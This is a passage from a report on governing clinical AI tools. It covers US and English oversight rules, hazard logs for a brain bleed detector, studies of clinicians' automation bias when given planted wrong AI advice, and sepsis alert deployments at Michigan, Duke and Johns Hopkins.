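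### The laboratory director's duties

American laboratories have firmer obligations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules for laboratories that test human samples for medical purposes. Exome sequencing counts as high-complexity testing, and the director of a laboratory that does this testing is responsible for its overall operation, including the quality of its results and the competence of its staff.

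The laboratory director must specify in writing which procedures each person may perform, whether that person needs supervision, and whether a supervisor or the director must review results before the laboratory reports them. This duty comes close to requiring part of an oversight plan. For a variant interpretation tool, the document could name the analyst who checks the ranked variants and the person who signs out the report.

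CLIA also requires a laboratory that designs its own test to establish the test's performance before reporting patient results. Inspectors normally visit every two years, and a laboratory that fails to correct serious problems can lose its certificate. But CLIA does not specify how far down a software-ranked list an analyst must look. In the Pittsburgh data, a quarter of the reported disease-causing variants were outside the software's "most likely" group, so how far the analyst looks affects whether a child gets a diagnosis.

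In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in device regulation of laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. CLIA and accreditation therefore remain the main controls on an in-house exome test. A company that sells variant software to laboratories cannot rely on the court's decision to avoid device law, because the case concerned tests that laboratories develop for their own use.

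Many American laboratories choose inspection by the College of American Pathologists. Its checklists for DNA sequencing require a laboratory to validate its bioinformatics pipeline and any changes to it, and to track versions. An AI model that ranks variants within that pipeline falls under the same requirements. These requirements mostly cover the software, though, and a laboratory could meet them without measuring whether its analysts notice a bad ranking. The College reissues its checklists every year, so the director should check the current edition for items specific to AI.

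### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends formal governance, checks for risk and bias, staff training, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events, and also covers privacy, transparency and data security. A hospital could build a sensible oversight plan from this guidance, but it is voluntary and does not specify who should do the work.

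The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body, goes further into what people should oversee. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* divides the familiar phrase "human in the loop" into four loops. For a bleed detector they would work roughly like this:

- In the design loop, radiologists help the developer decide how the screen shows a negative result or a failed analysis.
- In the clinical loop, the reporting radiologist accepts, changes or overrides the output.
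- In the governance loop, a hospital committee decides whether the evidence justifies using the detector, and for which patients.
- In the learning loop, named staff monitor its accuracy and take responsibility for updates.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that having a clinician check the software's output is not enough, because doctors are trained in medicine and see only limited information about the software during a consultation. It wants organisations to share responsibility and proposes federal rules in place of differing state laws.

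AMIA also describes tools with a clinician in the loop as generally lower risk than autonomous ones, which is in some tension with its explanation of why that clinician may be unable to judge the output. These are proposals to policymakers, and hospitals do not have to follow them.

### England's clinical safety standard

England has a standard for organisations that use health software. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) sets out DCB0160, which covers the deployment, use, maintenance and decommissioning of health IT systems. Its companion, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. The 2018 version extended DCB0160 to medical devices, so it covers a bleed detector.

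DCB0160 requires the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer leads the clinical safety work and reviews its results. Senior managers must provide the necessary staff and resources.

The hazard log lists how the system could harm a patient, what might cause that harm, and what the hospital does about it. Staff update the log as they discover new problems. The clinical safety case report contains the argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use in that hospital. Managers need this argument before they approve the system for live use, and staff must revisit it when the system changes substantially.

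The manufacturer's safety documents are a starting point. They may show that a bleed detector can miss small bleeds, but the deploying hospital has to add hazards the manufacturer doesn't know about, such as having one radiologist cover two hospitals on Sunday nights.

### A missed bleed in the hazard log

For example, a hospital might record this hazard: "A patient with a brain bleed does not receive treatment in time because nobody recognises the bleed on CT." The possible harm is death or permanent disability. The log could list four causes and their controls as follows. The times and sample sizes are examples.

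| Cause | Control | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not mark the bleed. | The radiologist reads the whole scan before she looks at the AI result. | Reporting radiologist |
| The software fails to analyse the scan. | The reading list displays "not analysed" and alerts the imaging support desk. | Imaging systems manager |
| Marked scans push an unmarked scan down the list. | A radiologist reads every emergency scan within 60 minutes, even if it has no mark. | Duty radiologist |
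| The radiologist looks less carefully when there is no mark. | A second radiologist re-reads 100 unmarked scans each month. | Head of neuroradiology |

The "not analysed" message is a stronger control than a reminder to be careful, because it still works when the radiologist is tired. The monthly re-reading mainly protects later patients.

The safety officer next estimates the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. These controls can make it less likely that someone misses a bleed, but an untreated bleed remains just as dangerous.

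In the Danish data, the software missed 8 of the 63 bleeds in 844 scans, and the first-year resident missed 3. If nobody read the scans the software left unmarked, roughly one bleed would be missed for every 105 scans.

Now suppose a radiologist with the resident's miss rate reads every unmarked scan and recognises every bleed the software did mark. If her errors are independent of the software's, the expected number of missed bleeds is

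$$8 \times \frac{3}{63} \approx 0.4$$

per 844 scans, or about one in 2,200. This is an estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls.

The assumption of independence is weak because small or faint bleeds are difficult for both the software and the radiologist. If the software's eight misses included all three bleeds that the resident missed, the residual risk would be 3 in 844, or about one in 280, the same as the resident's miss rate without the software. The risk could be even higher if the absence of a mark makes her less attentive.

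The safety officer should therefore record the lower estimate as an assumption and replace it with the hospital's own re-reading results once there are enough. Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk must then decide whether the detector can go live. If the risk is too high, the hospital can add controls, limit the detector's use or leave it switched off.

### How firmly the standard binds, and what may replace it

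DCB0160 was still active in 2026. NHS England calls it mandatory, but the law only requires organisations to "have regard to" the current version, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This means they have to take it into account and should have a good reason for departing from it. Since July 2025, the law has also allowed information standards that organisations must comply with, and since February 2026 it has allowed these standards to bind IT providers too. NHS England expects to use such powers when it revises DCB0129 and DCB0160.

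A consultation on that revision closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England had already held 11 focus groups, which supported compulsory risk management but found the existing means of enforcing it insufficient. They also saw a gap in AI governance and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Khozam, a hospital pharmacist, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that the standards assume software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks. He has a point about those assumptions, but a hazard log can list changing performance as a hazard if the hospital keeps the log up to date.

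The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, had set up the independent commission a year earlier. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises proposals for continuous monitoring and for staged authorisation, in which a new model would first run under close supervision.

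Several of the 44 recommendations concern hospitals' responsibilities. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists Recommendation 28, on contracts that divide responsibility for risk controls between manufacturer and healthcare provider, and Recommendation 33, on staff training. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, clearer contracts are meant to keep staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". In the hazard log above, the contract could require the manufacturer to supply the "not analysed" message.

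Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that on 6 October the government agreed to take forward all 44 recommendations. This did not immediately change the law, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the details of many reforms are still unsettled. For now, English hospitals should continue to work with DCB0160.

### The same detector in two countries

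If a hospital in Leeds buys a bleed detector, an auditor can ask for the safety officer's name, the hazard log and the decision to accept the residual risk. If a hospital in Ohio buys the same detector, the auditor can ask for the FDA authorisation and any reports of serious harm, but whether the hospital has a comparable hazard analysis depends mostly on its own policy.

The English arrangement assigns responsibility better because it names a person before anything goes wrong. It can still become a formality if the hospital copies the manufacturer's log and never updates it. The two countries differ less in genomics, because an American laboratory director already has to put staff duties and review requirements in writing.

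Neither DCB0160 nor CLIA expressly requires seeded cases. A hospital could have a complete safety case, or a laboratory could hold a valid certificate, without knowing how often its reviewers catch a wrong output.

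## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong AI advice

Oversight plans usually assume that a competent person who sees a wrong output will reject it. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors in the AI's advice and measuring how often clinicians catch them. Most of these experiments are small, and most use breast images or written cases.

### Doctors trained to question the AI

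Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, which covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources, but did not have to.

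Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the advice that contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

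These averages appear to include the three cases in which the second group also had sound advice. If the second group matched the first on those three cases, its first-choice accuracy on the cases with planted errors was only about 62 per cent.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than from wrong advice misleading the second.

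### How far experience protects

The best-known earlier result comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

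Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test in Ankara with 20 radiology residents. The residents read text descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away, and each resident saw only one of them.

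| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Atman and colleagues: residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Atman and colleagues: residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

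Experience helped in both experiments, but much more in Ankara. The wrong advice hardly affected the senior residents there, while the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. This may be because the Ankara cases described the findings in words, so a low risk estimate clearly conflicted with a description of a malignant-looking lump. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has no such contradiction to notice.

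The junior residents also trusted the wrong estimates more than the senior residents did. Their median confidence rating for those estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the senior residents.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent, while very experienced readers' stayed at 63.3 per cent. This is some evidence for oversight plans that put a senior person in charge of checking, but not for relying on seniority alone.

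### When the AI misses a cancer

When an AI misses a cancer, it leaves the image unmarked, so the reader has no specific wrong finding to question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

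The same people also read the same cases unaided, so this experiment measures the harm from wrong advice more directly than a comparison between right and wrong advice. The eye tracking also suggests how this harm arises. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed the cancer, readers fixated less and looked for less time. They coped better with false marks. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), their specificity stayed good, meaning they seldom called a healthy breast suspicious because the AI had.

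The lower estimate of missed bleeds in the bleed detector's hazard log assumed that a radiologist reads an unmarked scan as well as she would without the software. Based on the figures from Taib and colleagues, out of 100 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader would overlook 29 when working alone and 61 with the AI switched on. The study had ten readers and a test set with an unusual number of AI errors, so it can't give a precise rate for any hospital, and brain scans may differ from mammograms. But a safety officer who uses the radiologist's unaided miss rate for unmarked scans is probably too optimistic.

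### Four remedies

After the 2023 study, Imaging Technology News (2023) reported Dratsch's proposed safeguards. Hospitals could show users how confident the system is, teach them how it reasons, and make sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Researchers have since tested some of these ideas and a few others.

#### Training and warnings

In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of AI training were still susceptible to wrong AI advice. Every participant had received the training, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Simple warnings also seem to offer little protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. That is discouraging for the part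 of the AI Act that relies on overseers' awareness of automation bias.

Training in the clinical task may help more. The senior residents in Ankara had all completed a dedicated breast imaging rotation, but they also had more years of experience overall, so the rotation may not be the only reason they did better.

#### Explanations

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues covering three diagnoses, clinicians working without AI were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Physician's Weekly reports that a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy to 61.7 per cent, or to 63.9 per cent with explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* notes that the improvement from explanations was not statistically significant.

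A smaller study, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, found a much larger benefit. Six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms. When the researchers deliberately gave them wrong AI advice without an explanation, automation bias occurred in 36.1 per cent of cases. The rate was about 17 per cent when the display highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

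Six readers are too few to settle the matter. Sánchez points out that software usually computes such explanations after the prediction, and that they may not reflect how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. Hospitals should test explanations locally.

#### Confidence signals

Of the remedies tested, this one was studied in the best trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 doctors trained in AI, who each assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each case. The light reflected the average rating that three language models from different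 families gave the recommendation.

The doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the true effect could be quite small. The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The planted errors may also have made the traffic light seem more reliable than it would be in practice. When a researcher replaces a sensible recommendation with a wrong one, other models have a good chance of flagging it. Real errors are more likely in cases that are hard for every model, and if all three raters make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

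Imaging researchers are working on similar displays. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography system that indicates how reliable its reading is, with a reported sensitivity of 93 per cent. That figure does not establish that radiologists reject more of the wrong readings.

#### Recording one's own reading first

A radiologist who writes down her own finding before seeing the AI result has at least looked at the scan without being influenced by the AI. Sánchez recommends a similar step for diagnosis, listing the possible causes before consulting the system, but notes that nobody has evaluated how this affects accuracy.

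It also has the benefit of leaving a record of what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated mammograms, reassessed them with AI and gave a reason for each change. When they changed the category, they said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A department with such records could count how often the tool led readers to correct a wrong reading and how often it led them to abandon a right one.

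Without such counts, doctors may not notice that a tool is faulty even when they see the evidence. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues with a fictitious disease. An AI incorrectly sorted patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, yet doctors who saw the results judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" group. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors missed that too.

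### Detection without AI after routine use

Even a careful overseer needs the skill to recognise an error. The main evidence that routine AI use may weaken that skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also appraises. It covered four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without the software. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after.

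Nineteen experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided procedures (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The decline remained after adjustment for other factors.

The main objection is that this was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation, so detection could have fallen because of the season, a wider trend at the centres or a change in the patients. For example, younger patients have fewer growths, so a somewhat younger group in the second period would lower the rate without any loss of skill. Three months is also a short time, and the study covers one country and one procedure.

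A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 per cent before the software was introduced, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and after adjustment the first and last phases hardly differed.

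The two studies measured detection at different times, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill could disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their own trial also has weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, and the trial ran long enough for doctors to improve or get worse for reasons other than AI.

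For trainees, the effect might even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that those who had learned with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

The Polish situation is closer to the one an oversight plan must address, because the person who checks the tool normally works with it every day. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends partly on the overseer's capability. If daily use of a bleed detector made radiologists slightly worse at finding bleeds, the hospital's main control for missed bleeds would weaken even though the written plan stayed the same.

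Skill also matters because the power to suspend a faulty detector is useful only if the department can read scans safely without it.

Sánchez suggests checking unaided performance at intervals, but admits that nobody knows how often to check or how large a sample is needed. In the Polish data, each endoscopist did about 42 unaided procedures before the change and 34 after it, and found adenomas in roughly 12 of the first group and 8 of the second. For any one doctor, that difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital could detect a decline across a department this way, but it would struggle to determine whether a particular doctor's skill had declined.

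### Results in favour of AI assistance

These experiments do not show that clinicians do better without AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, colonoscopy software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The software's advice in that trial contained only the errors it normally makes.

The evidence from mammography is positive but more modest. The Radiological Society of North America announced that AI had improved radiologists' accuracy in an eye-tracking study (RSNA, 2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, and a summary measure of how well they distinguished cancers from healthy breasts rose by 4 per cent with AI, but sensitivity and specificity did not change (Hall, 2025).

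People can also be more suspicious of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 per cent, against 85.0 per cent with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms.

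Whether a clinician and a tool do better together than either does alone depends on which of them is better at the task. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which pairing improved results when people outperformed the model and worsened them when the model outperformed people. The Danish resident missed fewer bleeds and raised fewer false alarms than the detector, so by this pattern pairing the two should help. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

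In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors scored 76 per cent on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. When a tool is that much better than its users, those who override it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. An oversight plan should therefore check whether overrides were correct as well as count them.

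### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

Critics of the bias experiments can object that the planted errors were far too common. In the main part of the 2023 mammography study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as were half of those given to the second group in Pakistan. Sánchez agrees and adds that the readings had no consequences for patients. On this view, the experiments show that wrong advice can sway clinicians, but they can't show how large the effect is in practice.

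The test sets also contain a far higher proportion of disease cases than clinicians see in ordinary work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, whereas screening finds around five cancers in every thousand women.

The objection is right about total harm, because a clinician can't follow wrong advice that never appears. Suppose a tool misses a share $m$ of cancers. Let $g$ be the gain in the reader's sensitivity on cancers the tool marks, and $l$ the loss on those it misses. The overall change in sensitivity is

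$$(1 - m)\,g - m\,l$$

The loss that Taib and colleagues measured gives an $l$ of 0.32. If the tool misses one cancer in ten, automation bias makes the reader miss about 3 more cancers in every 100, and the tool makes up for this if it raises the reader's sensitivity on the other 90 by 3.6 percentage points. If it misses three in ten, sensitivity on the other 70 has to rise by almost 14 points. A tool can therefore help readers find more cancers overall while making them less likely to catch the ones it misses, which may be why a trial with patients and an experiment with planted errors can seem to disagree.

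The objection is weaker when applied to each individual error. Someone who has seen two hundred correct outputs in a row has good reason to trust the next one, so rare errors could well be harder to catch than frequent ones. High error rates also occur outside laboratories, since nearly four in five of the Danish detector's marks were false.

### Applying the results to genetics

All of these experiments used images, procedures or written patient cases. None had a genomic analyst classify a variant after seeing a wrong software ranking, so a laboratory that applies the figures to its own staff is extrapolating.

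A similar bias is plausible because an analyst who sees a variant in the lower "candidate" group is in much the same position as a radiologist with an unmarked scan. But the hours she spends on each exome and the two people who review her work could reduce it. The reviewers offer less protection if they see only the variants she selected, because they cannot catch one she passed over. A laboratory can test for this bias by giving its analysts seeded cases in which the software ranks the causal variant low.

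## Sepsis alerts in three American hospital systems

In the experiments, researchers made sure that every clinician could see the AI's advice, but in a hospital an alert first has to reach someone with time to act on it. This is a particular problem with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Patients need treatment quickly, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in other illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

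Many American hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. Michigan Medicine used a commercial model that sent alerts directly to clinical staff. Duke University Hospital had a nurse review the predictions and call the physician. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, treating clinicians recorded on screen whether they agreed with the alert.

### Epic's model at Michigan

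Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released its first Sepsis Model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

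Hospital Pharmacy Europe misread the 0.63 as the share of sepsis cases the model identified. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that this share, the sensitivity, was only 33 per cent. It also gives the other two figures needed to work out the alert load. The specificity, or share of patients without sepsis who got no alert, was 83 per cent, and the positive predictive value, or share of alerted patients who had sepsis, was 12 per cent.

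Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involve sepsis, and the model flags 23 of these. It also flags 158 of the other 930 (17 per cent), for a total of 181 flagged patients, or 18 per cent. A clinician who reviews each of them once reads about eight alerts for every flagged patient who has sepsis, and the other 47 patients with sepsis get no alert.

In general, if $Se$ is the sensitivity, $Sp$ the specificity and $p$ the share of patients with sepsis,

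$$\text{alerts per true case} = 1 + \frac{(1 - Sp)(1 - p)}{Se \times p}$$

If only 2 per cent of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 26 alerts per true case. A hospital that estimates its workload from a study done elsewhere can therefore be badly wrong, even if the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places.

The Michigan study's figure rises to 109 patients per case if clinicians re-examine a patient every time the score is high and count only sepsis that develops within the next four hours.

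Epic had reported better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that the company used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis was not wrong. A hospital should therefore ask an AI provider how it defined a true case and the onset of sepsis.

The timing matters because the patient's record often shows when doctors suspect sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87 per cent overall, 63 per cent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Some of its correct alerts were therefore about patients whose doctors were already looking for an infection. The same article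 reports that staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the alerts in 2023.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The new model outperformed the old version at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

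The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model found 60 per cent of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 13 per cent of the patients above the threshold had sepsis, so a clinician would still review about eight patients per true case. With a similar review effort, the first version found 33 per cent of cases, although the two studies covered somewhat different patients.

Even the 60 per cent figure is too high, because the new model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it by then, and the researchers excluded them. Of every 100 Michigan patients with sepsis, 30 became septic before the model could give a reliable score, about 42 got an alert in advance and about 28 did not. The model may have missed more, because the study's definition of sepsis required cultures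 and antibiotics, which excluded patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations still had the first.

### A nurse and a telephone at Duke

Duke's earlier system sent automatic warnings to the treating staff, which led to alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes its replacement, Sepsis Watch, which Duke launched in its emergency department in November 2018. Sepsis Watch sends its output to a nurse on the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital.

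One nurse monitors Sepsis Watch on a tablet for a 12-hour shift, then hands the tablet to the next nurse. She also has other duties and usually isn't in the emergency department. The tablet shows every patient in the department as a coloured card. A red card means the model predicts a high risk of sepsis, and a black card means the patient already meets the criteria. A separate program checks those criteria every five minutes, so if the model misses a patient, the card still turns black once the signs are in the record.

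For each red or black card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. This call is the intervention point. If the physician agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and tracks the recommended steps, such as blood cultures and antibiotics, for three and six hours. If a step is late, the nurse calls again. The software cannot put a patient on the treatment list without the physician's confirmation.

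If the physician disagrees, the patient stays off the treatment list, though the nurse can continue to monitor the case. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven physicians. One nurse said she doesn't argue when a physician isn't worried, because the physician knows the patient and she sees only a screen. Another said it would be hard to press doctors who don't know her to give antibiotics.

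The physician's decision protects patients from unnecessary treatment when the software is wrong, but the nurse has little power to escalate the case if the physician makes a mistake. A hospital that copies this arrangement could let the nurse request an opinion from a second named physician when the risk stays high after a refusal.

The interviews show other weaknesses in relying on a human intermediary. A physician in the middle of a resuscitation could be out of reach for an hour or two. Nurses sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call, which shortened the early warning. Physicians found the calls disruptive, particularly when they contained nothing new. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Like Epic's first model, the Duke model uses clinicians' actions as inputs.

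Both groups still preferred a person to an automatic pop-up, which physicians said they were more likely to ignore. Nurses learned to discuss several patients in one call and to avoid calling during shift changes. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop the programme, which may have made the responses more favourable.

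A committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders governed the tool. The committee approved changes to the software and workflow, and received a weekly report on the number of patients flagged, how long they waited for the nurse's first decision, and whether treatment steps happened within three hours. The report did not count patients whom a physician judged not to have sepsis but who developed it later, which would have been the best test of the phone call as a safeguard.

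The published account doesn't show whether patients benefited. Sendak and colleagues planned to compare outcomes before and after the launch, but their paper gives only the pre-launch figures. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with better treatment compliance, but the percentages it quotes are the same pre-launch figures.

Duke extended the system to two community hospitals in June 2019. In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at another health system, Summa Health. This tested whether the model's predictions work elsewhere, but not whether the nurse's call does.

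Another hospital system also had nurses filter the alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the nurses passed about 55 per cent of them on to physicians.

### An answer on screen at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and deployed it in its five hospitals. A clinician who receives a TREWS alert can open it, look at the software's analysis and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. The person checking the alert can therefore also examine the patient and order treatment.

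Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. It flagged 82 per cent of the 9,805 visits in which a later review of the records found sepsis, so about one in four flagged visits was a true case. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of the alerts, 53 per cent within one hour and 73 per cent within three.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated. Only about half of these patients had sepsis according to a later review. Among patients who did have sepsis according to that review and whose alerts clinicians evaluated, clinicians did not confirm it in 29 per cent. Some of these decisions may have been right at the time, because the patient developed sepsis only afterwards. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient with sepsis lacked the typical symptoms, and a warning is most useful for those patients.

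The 89 per cent for TREWS and the 13 per cent for Epic's alerts are not enough to show that TREWS is the better design. The two percentages measure different things, since acknowledging an alert is not the same as recording a judgement on it. The TREWS alerts were also right about twice as often as those of the first Epic model at Michigan, which gave staff a reason to answer them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also points to the role of nurses and intensive care doctors in designing TREWS, though it says the contrast has several causes. A response rate alone also doesn't show whether the responses were right.

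### Why the mortality difference is uncertain

Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7 per cent, which implies adjusted mortality of roughly 17.6 per cent without prompt confirmation and 14.3 per cent with it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent one death for every 30 patients.

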